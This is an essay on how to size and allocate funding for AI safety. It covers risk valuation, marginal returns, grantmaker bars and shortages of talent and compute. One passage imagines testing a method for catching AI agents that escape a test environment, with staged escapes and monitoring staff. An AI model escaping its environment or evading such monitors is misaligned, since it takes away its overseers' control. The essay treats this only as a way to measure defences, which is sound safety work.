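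AI risk has the same lack of data, so Weitzman's warning about ruling out extreme outcomes applies. But Jones caps the loss at $10 million per person, so his budgets don't rely on infinite losses. In Growiec and Prettner's model, if the planner cares about all future years equally, a future in which humanity never dies out has infinite value, and any chance of extinction is unacceptable. They avoid this by discounting the future.

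Treating the loss as infinite doesn't help in choosing a budget. It would justify unlimited spending to reduce the risk from AI, but also from asteroids, nuclear war and engineered diseases. A programme that removes half the risk would also rank no higher than one that removes a billionth of it.

Lashkari mentions another way to deal with unreliable probabilities, choosing the action that does best if the worst plausible estimate is true. This gives a finite answer, but the answer depends entirely on which estimates count as plausible. The budget would be vast if the concerned forecasters' 25% is included, but might be zero if the highest plausible estimate is 1%.

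### Several catastrophes and one budget

Other dangers besides AI could also justify giving up a large share of income. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that a society should judge such dangers together, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing any one of them would be.

Suppose two disasters threaten a society, and preventing either one costs 25% of its income. Preventing a disaster adds 0.35 units of wellbeing. Using the same assumption as Jones about how the value of a dollar rises as people get poorer, the cost in wellbeing is:

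- Preventing one disaster: 1/0.75 − 1 ≈ 0.33
- Preventing the other as well: 1/0.5 − 1/0.75 ≈ 0.67

Each project is worth doing on its own, because 0.35 is more than 0.33. But paying for one makes the society poorer, so giving up another 25% would hurt twice as much, and it should stop after one. An economist who studied the disasters separately would recommend both projects, which would make people worse off.

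This is a serious problem for budgets like 15.8% of GDP, especially if pandemics and nuclear war could justify similar budgets. It hardly matters at the current scale of spending. Ten programmes that cost 0.1% of income each would raise the value of the last dollar by only about 2%, so we could safely judge them one by one.

Other dangers also reduce the value of protecting people from AI. If a person has a 20% chance of dying in a nuclear war, saving her from AI is worth only about 80% as much, because she may not live to benefit. Jones accounts for this by discounting the future more heavily, but argues that the other risks are small enough to make little difference.

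### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from being born. Longtermists, who give great weight to humanity's distant future, think this is the main reason to prevent it. If trillions of people could live in the future, even a tiny reduction in the risk would save an enormous number of expected lives. Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) and Jason Matheny's *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* (2007) used the value of life to argue for spending much more on such risks.

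Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism but think this argument would justify too much. A government that followed it would cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, and build underground colonies whose residents never leave. Voters would reject such a government. Shulman and Thornley also criticise Matheny for counting future people and then comparing the result with cost limits designed for medical care. A government that funded everything under those limits would spend far more than its citizens want. They prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they expect to achieve nearly as much, with some extra money for projects such as refuges if the public is willing to pay for them.

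The philosopher David Thorstad makes a different objection to the argument in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction every century forever, a later disaster will probably kill humanity even if we remove this century's risk, so removing it doesn't save trillions of people. Removing this century's risk extends the expected future from nine centuries to ten, or from 99 to 100 if the risk is 1% every century. The gain is one century in both cases, so believing in a higher risk doesn't make safety work more valuable.

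Longtermists usually reply that the present is especially dangerous and that the risk will fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, removing a 10% risk now would add about 100 centuries to humanity's expected future. The value of the distant future therefore depends on a prediction about safety hundreds of years from now, for which there is even less evidence than for the risk this century.

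Jones is optimistic in assuming that the danger passes permanently after one period. But he gives future people only modest weight, counting one for each person alive today and valuing a newborn's life at twice the remaining life of an average American. Including them raises his best baseline budget from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. With consistent units, it raises the budget from zero to about 5%, so at a 1% risk, whether to spend anything can depend on whether future people count.

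## Estimating what extra money would buy

Jones's budgets depend on how effectively spending reduces risk, which nobody has measured. A funder can partly avoid this problem by finding the smallest cut in risk that would make the next $1 billion worth spending, then judging whether the money could plausibly achieve it.

### The break-even test

At Jones's $10 million a life, $1 billion is worth spending if it prevents 100 expected deaths. For the United States:

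- $1 billion ÷ $10 million per life = 100 lives
- 100 lives ÷ 340 million people ≈ 3 in 10 million

The next $1 billion therefore breaks even if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone by 3 in 10 million. Using a different value for a life changes this figure little. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* gives the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021 as about $7 million to $16.5 million per life, for which the required reduction is between 2 and 4 in 10 million.

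The required cut is so small that a project with one chance in a thousand of lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points would pass. Many useless projects would pass too, because nobody can measure such a small change. The test also compares safety spending only with what people would have bought for themselves if the government had left them the money. It assumes that the spending takes effect in time and does no harm. It leaves out smaller disasters and everyone outside the United States, and counting either would make the required cut even smaller.

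### The comparison with global health

A donor who could save lives more cheaply elsewhere needs a stricter test. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the cost of saving a life at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for payments that encourage Nigerian parents to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. These are averages for money that GiveWell directed in 2022–2024. At a round $5,000:

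- $1 billion ÷ $5,000 per life = 200,000 lives
- 200,000 lives ÷ 8 billion people = 25 in a million

That is about 85 times the cut the break-even test requires. How demanding it is depends on the size of the initial risk.

| Risk before the extra $1 billion | Share of it to remove, break-even test | Share of it to remove, global health test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 1% | 0.003% | 0.25% |
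| 10% | 0.0003% | 0.025% |

If every billion dollars reduced the risk by the same amount, a programme that just passed the health test would eliminate a 1% risk for $400 billion, or a 0.1% risk for $40 billion.

Two commenters on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* disagreed about which test is right. One objected that $5,000 a life is about 2,000 times cheaper than Jones's $10 million. The other replied that Jones was writing for American policymakers, who count American lives at official values. A foundation that funds both AI safety and malaria work, such as Coefficient, has reason to use the stricter $5,000 test, but a finance ministry that would never spend the money on malaria abroad has little reason to do so.

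The stricter test assumes that health charities could save lives at $5,000 each with another $1 billion, which is doubtful. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), $303 million, or 71% of the money it directed in 2025, went to programmes other than its top charities, leaving only about $124 million for the programmes behind the $5,000 figure. If the extra $1 billion pushed the cost to $10,000 a life, the required cut in AI risk would halve. On the other hand, these charities mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.

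Many good studies support the health figures, but a claim that a safety grant passes the test is a guess. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 safety proposals would pass, the rest would achieve nothing, and an evaluator judges nine in ten of each kind correctly. She would approve 9 of the good proposals and 99 of the useless ones, so only one in twelve of her grants would do any good. A proposal she approves would therefore be worth funding only if success would produce roughly twelve times the required cut.

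### Three shapes of return

The effect of the next $1 billion also depends on how much money came before it. If returns decline steadily, each extra $1 billion might do 10% less good than the last. A graph of the risk removed then climbs quickly, bends gradually and ends up almost level. If returns are logarithmic, every doubling of the budget removes the same amount of risk, and the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the budget. That graph bends much sooner but never quite levels off. The table sets the value of the next dollar at a budget of $0.55 billion to 100.

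| Annual budget | Value of the next dollar, steady decline | Value of the next dollar, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| $0.55 billion | 100 | 100 |
| $1.8 billion | 88 | 31 |
| $5.5 billion | 59 | 10 |

The first two budgets are what donors gave in 2025 and the most they may give in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. If returns are logarithmic, this increase cuts the value of the next dollar to about a third of its 2025 level. If donors give only the cautious estimate of $760 million, the next dollar keeps 72% of its value. The result also depends on whether spending by companies and governments is included. If they spent a constant $1 billion on similar work in both years, the rise in donations to $1.8 billion would leave the next dollar with 55% of its value.

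AI safety may still be worth funding even if an extra dollar does only a third as much good as before. If that dollar once did ten times as much good as a dollar spent on malaria nets, it would still do about three times as much, but if it once did only twice as much, donors would now do more good by buying nets.

One forum model of the safety workforce uses a logarithmic curve and assumes that 100,000 people would reduce existential risk by 20 percentage points. Under that assumption, adding one career to a field of 350 people lowers the risk by 49 in a million, and adding one to a field of 3,500 would lower it by a tenth as much. But the same formula implies that the first 350 people had already reduced the risk by about ten points, which is hard to believe of such a small group.

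The third shape is a threshold, where the graph stays flat at the bottom and then jumps. A system for verifying a treaty on AI chips might be like this, since half a system could be useless. If the threshold is $5 billion and the field has $1.8 billion, another $1 billion buys nothing. The field would need another $3.2 billion to get a working system.

A funder rarely knows where the threshold is. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.8 billion to $10 billion, each extra $1 billion within that range has about a 12% chance of crossing it. Expected returns would then rise linearly with spending, and a run of disappointing results would not be a reason to stop.

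The curve can also move from year to year. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that there are many more good projects than there were recently, because better AI models have given safety researchers new tools and more qualified people want to do the work. A shortage of people or computing power would have the opposite effect. Comparing results from 2025 and 2026 therefore couldn't show which shape is right, even if someone had measured them.

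### Where grantmakers set the bar

Grantmakers mostly rank grants against each other instead of using these curves. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments on AI and other long-term risks in November 2022, after a fall in Meta's share price and the loss of other funders. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, explains how Open Philanthropy then chose a new bar for funding. Staff ranked nearly all the grants from the previous 18 months by asking, for any two, which they would keep if they could make only one. They divided the list into tiers and worked out how much it would cost to fund everything above each cut-off.

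They compared those costs with how long the money would last. At a 5% return after inflation, spending about 8% of the initial capital every year would use it up in around 20 years, and spending 5.5% would take around 50. Of the money they had already granted, 40% would have met the cut-off they chose, and another 30% would have met it under certain conditions.

In this exercise, the amount of capital is known and the grants are ranked by judgement. Staff can use the ranking to decide which grants to make first with a given budget, but not to judge whether the last grant does more good than spending the money on malaria nets, or whether the budget is the right size. Karnofsky writes that the ideal would be to estimate the value per dollar of every grant, but that the results of the attempts he had seen weren't convincing enough to overrule less formal judgement.

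The Long-Term Future Fund scores applications from −5 to +5 and funds those whose average is above a threshold. An August 2023 post on the EA Forum reports that the threshold had risen from 2.0 to 2.9 in less than a year, because applications improved while donations fell. The post uses fictional grants based on real applications to show what lower thresholds would let in. With $100,000 for six months, the fund might pay a computer scientist $55,000 to look for new ways in which advanced models fail. With $10 million, it might also pay $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the fund's managers don't consider especially useful.

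These examples are decent evidence that returns decline, at least for small grants to individuals, but they can't show how fast. The managers mainly judge whether a grant belongs above or below the threshold, so a grant that scores 4 isn't necessarily twice as good as one that scores 2.

The next dollar can also be worth more from one donor than from another. In 2025, Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could usually find them grants two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal safety grants of Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Good Ventures declines some promising projects, and policy groups gain credibility from having several funders. Many groups also limit the share of their budget that comes from one source, so $1 from a new donor can let them accept another $1 from Good Ventures.

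The multiple is a judgement by an organisation that was trying to recruit donors, and outsiders can't see the marginal spending it uses as a baseline. The matching effect is also easy to exaggerate, because Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on something else. If that alternative was 80% as good, the new donor should take credit for only 20 cents of the Good Ventures dollar.

*Stop donating to AI safety research* makes a similar case for political advocacy, arguing that research non-profits already have plenty of money. US donors can't deduct gifts to such advocacy from their taxes. For someone who would save 40% in tax, giving $100 to a research charity costs $60, so a dollar given to advocacy has to do more than about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar given to research to be the better choice.

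### The price of a 0.01-point cut

Some people have estimated what it costs, or should cost, to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points (1 in 10,000). For a reduction of that size, the United States could pay up to $340 billion under the break-even test, and a donor could pay up to $4 billion under the global health test.

In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, Nuño Sempere (2026) argues that people often confuse what a reduction in existential risk is worth with what they should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Similarly, a donor who has already decided to reduce existential risk shouldn't pay $4 billion for a reduction available for $100 million.

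The two are easily confused, as one of the higher published figures shows. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy mentioned $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for a 0.01-percentage-point cut in risk. Commenters in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) pointed out that this was a conservative figure for faster responses to new diseases, and that her organisation expected AI work to be more cost-effective. At $20 billion, saving each present life would cost $25,000, five times as much as with malaria nets, so the case for paying it depends on giving weight to future generations.

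Linch Zhang, a researcher who later helped run the Long-Term Future Fund, gave the best-known answer in that discussion. He was comfortable paying $100 million for 0.01 points and leaned slightly against paying $1 billion. In October 2025 Eric Neyman published a much more specific estimate in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*. Bores, a New York politician who wrote a state law on AI safety, was running for Congress.

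| Estimate | Cost of a 0.01-point cut | Inputs that someone could measure | Inputs that somebody judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, what to pay | $100 million to $1 billion | None | How good one unnamed project is; how much money donors will have |
| Sempere, a price funders should jump at | $5.4 million | Money available to reduce existential risk | Total existential risk |
| Sempere, the most anyone should pay | $3 billion | Wages | The largest effort humanity could make; that it would remove all the risk |
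| Sempere, cost of safety research | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Number of researchers, their cost and years of work | How much risk they have removed |
| Neyman, donations to Bores | $4 million to $5 million | How campaign money affects elections | How much one member of Congress would reduce the risk |

Zhang worked backwards from a project that other people had become willing to fund. A year later he called his figures "very not robust" and worried that people would base large decisions on them. Some people did adopt them, including a commenter who judged Neyman's estimate against the $100 million figure. Another participant in the 2021 discussion got $34 million to $340 million by assuming that the Long-Term Future Fund does 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. He said this was the wrong method because it assumes the answer. These figures are similar partly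 because people borrowed from each other, so their agreement is weak evidence.

Sempere published his estimates in July 2026 but made them a few years earlier. For safety research, he assumed that between 300 and 10,000 people had worked for three to seven years at $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and had reduced existential risk by between 0.01 and 2 percentage points. Those assumptions put the total cost of their work between $63 million and $10.5 billion. Better counting would narrow that range a great deal, but the guess for how much the work reduced risk would still vary by a factor of 200.

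Neyman first estimated that an extra percentage point in Bores's chance of winning would cost $85,000 to $105,000, so a whole victory would cost $8.5 million to $10.5 million. He then assumed that a victory would lower existential risk by 0.02 percentage points, so each 0.01-point reduction would cost half as much as a victory. Michael Dickens (2025) set out to check Neyman's work in *Epistemic Spot Check* because few people check such estimates. Past elections provide evidence for the first step, but there is no comparable evidence for the second. If a victory lowered risk by a tenth as much as Neyman assumed, each 0.01-point reduction would cost about $40 million to $50 million. If it had no effect on risk, the spending would buy no reduction at all.

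Dividing a field's total achievement by its size gives the average result per person, which can overstate what an additional person would add. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* explains that 500 people probably have much more than half the chance of success that 1,000 would have, so the second 500 add less. The average also hides large differences between people. If a tenth of researchers produce nine tenths of the results, a typical new recruit may achieve a small fraction of the average.

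The most recent estimates are no more precise. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, from April 2026, calculates that a researcher saves one expected life per year of work on pessimistic assumptions and one per five minutes of work on middling ones. If a researcher costs $150,000 a year, that is $150,000 a life in the pessimistic case and about $6 in the middling case. The first figure is thirty times what the best health charities spend to save a life, and the second is about 1/800 of what they spend. Most of the gap comes from one judgement about how much risk the whole field will remove. The pessimistic case assumes a 1% chance of removing 1% of the risk, and the middling case assumes a 50% chance of removing 5%, which makes the expected reduction 250 times as large.

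Simple mistakes can matter as much as hard judgements. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, used a 0.75% risk of catastrophe and attributed it to a forecasting group that had estimated 25%. He also cited a forecast that didn't exist. A member of the group noticed both errors, and Hazem now endorses the article only as an illustration of sceptical assumptions.

### Counting research instead of risk

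In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, commissioned models of programmes that bring people into the field. The models measure benefits in research years rather than estimating risk, and adjust those years for the researcher's experience and ability and for the topic's relevance to safety. A programme's benefit is the number of adjusted research years expected with it minus the number expected without it.

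| Programme | Cost | Research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a fellowship for students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| A university student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| A workshop at a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| A social event at a major AI conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

Organisers know what these events cost and can count who came, but they have to judge how much the events changed the guests' later research, which accounts for nearly all the benefit. If a research year costs $150,000, the social event produced $22.5 million worth of research for $5,200. It may well have been a bargain, but a return of more than 4,000 to one is a good reason to check the assumptions. A funder also couldn't repeat the result many times, because the same people would come to the next party.

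The choice between students and professionals depends on when research is most valuable. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so a year of research today is worth six years of research done eight years from now, about when a university student might finish a doctorate. If research instead became 20% more valuable every year, because more advanced systems were available to study, a year of research today would be worth only 0.23 of a year then. Switching to this second assumption would make student programmes about 26 times as valuable.

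The Center published its code, so outsiders could find problems. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes a tenfold difference in ability, but a commenter found that every ability setting he checked was equal to one. The models also give no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, so they can't help a funder choose between research and policy.

### Evidence that past grants worked

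A randomised trial would settle many of these questions in medicine, but Sempere points out that nobody can run one on existential risk, because that would require several copies of the world. Funders have to look at intermediate results instead, and the easiest ones to count are weak evidence.

Counting papers gives a minor result the same weight as a major discovery, and includes papers that someone else would soon have written. Headcounts can also include people who would have entered the field anyway. Coefficient Giving lists among its successes that 4,500 people have taken BlueDot Impact's courses, and that 80% of the alumni of MATS, a research training programme, go on to work in AI safety and security. But people who apply to MATS already want to do this work. If 60% of the applicants who narrowly missed a place also entered the field, the programme would add about 20 people for every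 100 it trained, not 80.

Sempere suggests comparing the later careers of people just above and just below a programme's bar for admission. The two groups should be similar in ability, so a difference between them would be fairly good evidence of the programme's effect on careers, but not of whether those careers made anyone safer.

Coefficient also lists Cybench, a test of hacking ability that several developers and government institutes now use to check models before release. A test like this can show that a model is dangerous, but the risk falls only if someone delays the release, fixes the model or restricts who can use it. A better score on a safety test is also weak evidence that risk has fallen, since a developer can train a model to pass the test, and some scores rise simply because models become more capable.

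The best evidence would connect a grant to a decision or a failure rate. A funder could look for a company that wrote down its release plans, then changed them because of a test she paid for. She could also pay for an experiment. If she has funded a method for detecting AI agents that break out of a test environment, testers could stage 200 escapes without warning the staff on duty, who would have the new method for half of them. If the staff catch 40 of the 100 escapes without it and 85 of the 100 with it, the method has reduced missed escapes by three quarters.

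That would be a real achievement, but estimating how much it would cut existential risk still takes a guess, because the experiment's result doesn't depend on how likely missed escapes are to kill everyone. If that chance is 0.1% a year, removing three quarters of it is worth up to $30 billion a year on the global health test, compared with up to $30 million if the chance is one in a million.

### Safety grants that do harm

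All the curves above assume that extra money lowers the risk or does nothing, but some people think that much of the field's money has raised it. In Sempere's account, safety advocates' warnings that AI would become extremely powerful may have drawn the attention of people who wanted that power or the profits from it. He notes that the rationalist community, an online movement from which much of the safety field grew, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' success then attracted imitators who cared less about safety.

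A grant can also do harm by making AI more useful. Suppose a project lowers existential risk by 1 in 10,000 but brings advanced AI forward by a week. If an extra year of preparation would lower the risk by one percentage point, losing a week would raise it by about 1.9 in 10,000, so the project would do more harm than good.

The usual reply is that a small grant is very unlikely to change the industry's timetable by even a week. That is much more convincing now than when AI companies were starting out. Sempere similarly argues that even if safety advocates once did harm by drawing attention to AI, so many people are now interested in it that a little more attention makes hardly any difference. These arguments don't apply to a technique that directly makes models more capable, which could still speed up development if many companies adopted it.

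A funder can also choose projects with less potential for harm. Sempere gives interpretability as an example, though other people in the field consider it one of the riskier kinds of research. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* says that some people's work is probably harmful overall, but that everyone disagrees about whose. The Long-Term Future Fund refuses to make grants that its managers expect to do net harm, however much money it has, but this only works if the managers can recognise such grants.

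Sempere's cost range for safety research leaves out any harm the research does. If harm cancelled half the benefit, every cost in the range would double. The top would rise from $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for 0.01 points, still within the $4 billion limit from the global health test. If harm cancelled three quarters of the benefit, the top would be $5 billion, which is over the limit. If harm cancelled all of the benefit, extra money would buy no safety.

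## Finding out whether money is the limit

Even a good project achieves nothing if nobody is free to run it. Extra money helps only if it buys more of whatever the field is shortest of.

### How a bottleneck works

Suppose that every safety project needs one senior researcher and $500,000 a year, and that the world has 100 such researchers.

- number of projects = the smaller of (senior researchers) and (money ÷ $500,000)

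The field runs 50 projects on $25 million a year, and another $25 million doubles its output. At $50 million, every researcher has a project, so the next $50 million adds nothing until there are more senior researchers.

Money can help train more of them, but this takes time. Say each of the 100 takes on a trainee for three years at $150,000 a year and spends a fifth of her time supervising. The trainees cost $45 million, which the spare $50 million covers. Output drops from 100 projects a year to 80 for three years, then rises to 200 if donors are willing to pay for them. The field makes up the lost projects about seven months into the fourth year. If the dangerous AI systems arrive before then, the field will have completed fewer projects than it would have without the training.

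A quicker way is to hire people from other jobs. Suppose an extra $200,000 a year would attract 20 more researchers, but the original 100 have to get the same raise. The extra pay for all 120 costs $24 million, and the 20 new projects cost another $10 million at the old rate of $500,000 each. Each additional project therefore costs $1.7 million, more than three times the old rate. Absorptive capacity, meaning how much new money a field can use in a given time without a sharp fall in quality, is thus a matter of degree. The true cost is higher if some of the 20 were already doing safety work at an AI company.

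### The signs of each shortage

Outsiders can't observe a bottleneck directly, but they can look for its effects.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Funders turn down good proposals | Money is short | Reviewers lack time, or even better proposals exist |
| Money stays unspent | People, ideas or reviewers are short | Donors are saving for later |
| Vacancies stay open | Qualified people are short | The employer pays too little or is too selective |
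| Pay rises | Employers are competing for scarce people | Donors have become more generous |
| The quality of funded work falls | Money has outrun its good uses | The field is trying riskier ideas |

Combinations of signs are more informative than single signs. A funder that rejects good proposals after spending its whole budget lacks money, but one that rejects them with plenty of money left probably lacks reviewers or is saving for later.

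The UK's Alignment Project shows that even good data can be hard to interpret. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available, or about £450,000 each. Funding the other 41 at the same average would have cost about £18 million more. Money was the limit if those 41 were nearly as good as the winners, but if they failed on quality, another £18 million would have funded weak research. The 7.5% success rate doesn't show which was the case. Neither do the roughly 700 early rejections, because the institute screened for relevance and feasibility as well as innovation.

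The institute planned to open a second round in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme this year as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A gap between rounds can waste some of the interest the first round created, because researchers who spent months improving a rejected proposal may have nowhere to send it.

### Researchers, mentors and founders

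The evidence for a shortage of experienced people is fairly strong. MATS Research, which runs the MATS training programme, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Many said they could not take on more junior researchers even when they had the money, because each senior researcher can supervise only a few well. They therefore hire people who need almost no supervision and rely heavily on recommendations from colleagues they trust. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the field's hiring needs, also finds a good supply of young technical researchers and too few senior researchers to mentor them.

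The supply of newcomers has grown very quickly. By one count, about 20 research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026. A rough extrapolation puts the whole field at about 1,400 full-time workers. That is probably too low, but the fellowships may still be training more people in a year than the field employs. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. A programme this size, with nearly one mentor per fellow, needs many senior people, even if most of them give it only a few hours a week.

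Many of these trainees seem to find jobs in the field. MATS reported in its call for autumn 2026 that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work in AI safety or security. It now reports 75% for all alumni who graduated before 2026. The lower figure could mean jobs are getting scarcer, but recent graduates have also had less time to find one.

More money can relieve a shortage of mentors by paying research managers to take over planning and supervision, or by paying experienced people in other fields to switch. It can also fund longer fellowships, since some of the employers MATS Research interviewed found three months too short to tell whether someone can work independently. Some of the larger organisations had room to grow but couldn't hire because of internal limits on headcount, which a donor can do little about.

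Founders and managers may be even harder to find than researchers. People who run training programmes say that research vacancies attract dozens of qualified applicants, while posts for programme managers or chiefs of staff often get hundreds of applications but five or fewer from qualified people. They were promoting a new programme for such people, so they had an interest in reporting a shortage. But two other developments suggest that others see the same shortage. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, and Coefficient Giving has started Project Tailwind to find people who could set up new organisations.

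### Whether grantmakers are the limit

Some funders argue that the scarcest people are those who decide where the money goes. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety over the next several years, but that very few people could find and check projects for them. He leads AI grantmaking work at Coefficient, and expected a new hire there to direct more than $30 million in the first year, possibly over $100 million. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year.

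The writer Scott Alexander objected in the comments under Muehlhauser's post. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary grantmakers who assess such groups in a month or two. If this works, Coefficient could do the same. Muehlhauser replied that a good organisation might lack money because it wants a wider range of donors, because its extra projects fall below Coefficient's bar, or because Coefficient's staff haven't had time to look at it again. Only the last of these is a shortage of grantmakers. An organisation that wants more donors is short of money from funders other than Coefficient, and a project below Coefficient's bar may still be good enough for someone else to fund.

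Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, divided the estimated 1,400 people in the field by about 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker, which he thought was easily manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that dividing the current headcount is a mistake because much of the work is bringing new people into the field. That is fair, but it doesn't explain why the next hire would direct so much money. Coefficient has about 70 staff working on AI safety. If they commit $1 billion this year, that is about $14 million each, less than half of what Muehlhauser expects from a new hire. Many of the 70 may not make grants themselves, which could explain the difference.

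Vacancies at Coefficient stay open partly because of its own standards. Muehlhauser wrote that hiring rounds often end with fewer hires than planned, and that Coefficient had extended a deadline because of too few applications. The round eventually drew over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that an applicant posted in June. Muehlhauser thinks rounds fall short because few applicants meet the bar and managers have little time to train the rest. Coefficient could test whether its bar is too high by giving small grantmaking budgets to some applicants who narrowly missed it and comparing their grants with those of its regular staff.

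Coefficient Giving's procedures also limited its grantmaking. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* explains that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. The foundation approved $10 million for a mathematics institute led by Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. A shortage of trained people alone couldn't have eased this much within months. Faster approval could lead to weaker grants, and Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient, said in June that the field was already checking grants less rigorously than a year before.

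Coefficient still says staff time is its main constraint, and it expects to keep turning down some good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. It also expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, though its grantees will spend part of that after 2026. Redwood Research has more than $70 million for two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, has $68 million for three.

Aaron Scher, another commenter, set out what grantmakers might do in each combination of money and applicants.

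| | Little money | Plenty of money |
|---|---|---|
| Many strong applicants | A few grantmakers choose the best | Lower the bar, and perhaps hire more grantmakers to avoid harmful projects |
| Few strong applicants | Grantmakers raise funds or do safety work themselves | Unclear; perhaps create new organisations, or do safety work themselves |

Scher thought Coefficient's situation was closest to having plenty of money but few strong applicants. Coefficient responds by identifying gaps and recruiting people to fill them, which takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications. Whether it needs many more grantmakers therefore depends on how well recruiting founders works. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far, but Scher had seen no evidence to justify much confidence, and new organisations take years to show results.

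People have argued for years about whether the field lacks talent or funding, partly because almost everyone can point to a shortage of what they themselves provide. The answer also varies between organisations. An established laboratory may have more money than mentors, while a political group that big foundations avoid may have capable staff but no money to pay them. A donor learns more by asking an organisation what it would do with another $1 million over the next 12 months and whom it would hire.

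### Computing power and access to models

For most safety experiments, a shortage of computing power is a shortage of money, because researchers can rent chips. Coefficient encourages its grantees to ask for bigger computing budgets. MATS raised its computing budget per fellow from $12,000 for summer 2026 to $24,000 for winter 2027, and its stipend from $15,000 to $19,200. The larger increase for computing suggests that it was holding fellows back more than pay was, or at least that MATS thought so. But no charity could afford an experiment that requires training one of the largest models.

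Access to models is harder to buy. Hiring managers interviewed by MATS Research distinguished research on new safety methods from the work of building them into a product, where a change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders can't study the product work. They also usually need the company's permission to investigate an incident. Redwood and METR could examine the July breach only because OpenAI invited them. The UK's institute has priority access to leading models through its position in government. If a group has staff and a budget but lacks the access to run the tests it wants, a larger grant won't help, but a law requiring companies to provide access might.

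### Ideas and political will

A field can have enough people and still lack ideas worth testing. The interviews by MATS Research suggest that the most valuable and elusive skill is research taste, the ability to choose a promising question and decide when to drop it. At the time, employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within existing lines of research. But most of the technical organisations expected people who can open new lines to become more valuable within two years, because AI would do more of the routine work.

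Money helps find new ideas, since a funder can back many unlikely ones at once. The Alignment Project funds economists and physicists as well as computer scientists, partly in the hope that other fields have useful tools. But if all the new grants go to variations on the same few methods, or reviewers keep seeing similar proposals, a bigger budget will probably produce more papers without much more safety.

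Political will limits work that only a government can put into effect, such as mandatory testing. Donors can pay experts to draft a law and campaigners to promote it, but they can't make legislators pass it. Good proposals that no government adopts suggest this limit. Governance groups are also short of people who know how government works from the inside. MATS Research found that candidates mostly learn this by working in government. Political will can also change suddenly after an incident, and then a group with a finished proposal and experienced staff is much more useful than one that is just starting to write.

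### The Resolution grant

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, to Resolution, shows how a funder can give money without knowing what the limit will be. Resolution is a non-profit led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. It studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, with an emphasis on mathematical theory and rigorous experiments. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports that the non-profit was a month old when it announced the grant in July. The grant is around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it started as a non-profit.

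Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million of the grant is a base, including a small budget for grants to others. The remaining $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. If Resolution can't find enough good people, or needs less computing than it expected, Coefficient can use the $52 million elsewhere, where it would pay for about 18 months of Redwood's expansion. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, and waiting for more evidence about hiring would have taken time that both sides considered scarce.

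The condition has drawbacks. A new organisation may hesitate to offer long contracts if it isn't sure of a third of its money. It also has a reason to lower its hiring standards if the target is a number of hires. Coefficient could prevent this by judging the quality of the hires itself, but that would take more of its grantmakers' time.

The benefit to the field also depends on where the hires come from. Resolution pays well above non-profit and academic levels, though it can't match the equity that leading AI companies offer. The field grows if Resolution attracts mathematicians who had never worked on AI. But if half of its researchers would have done equally good safety work elsewhere, it spends twice as much per researcher added to the field as it does per researcher employed.

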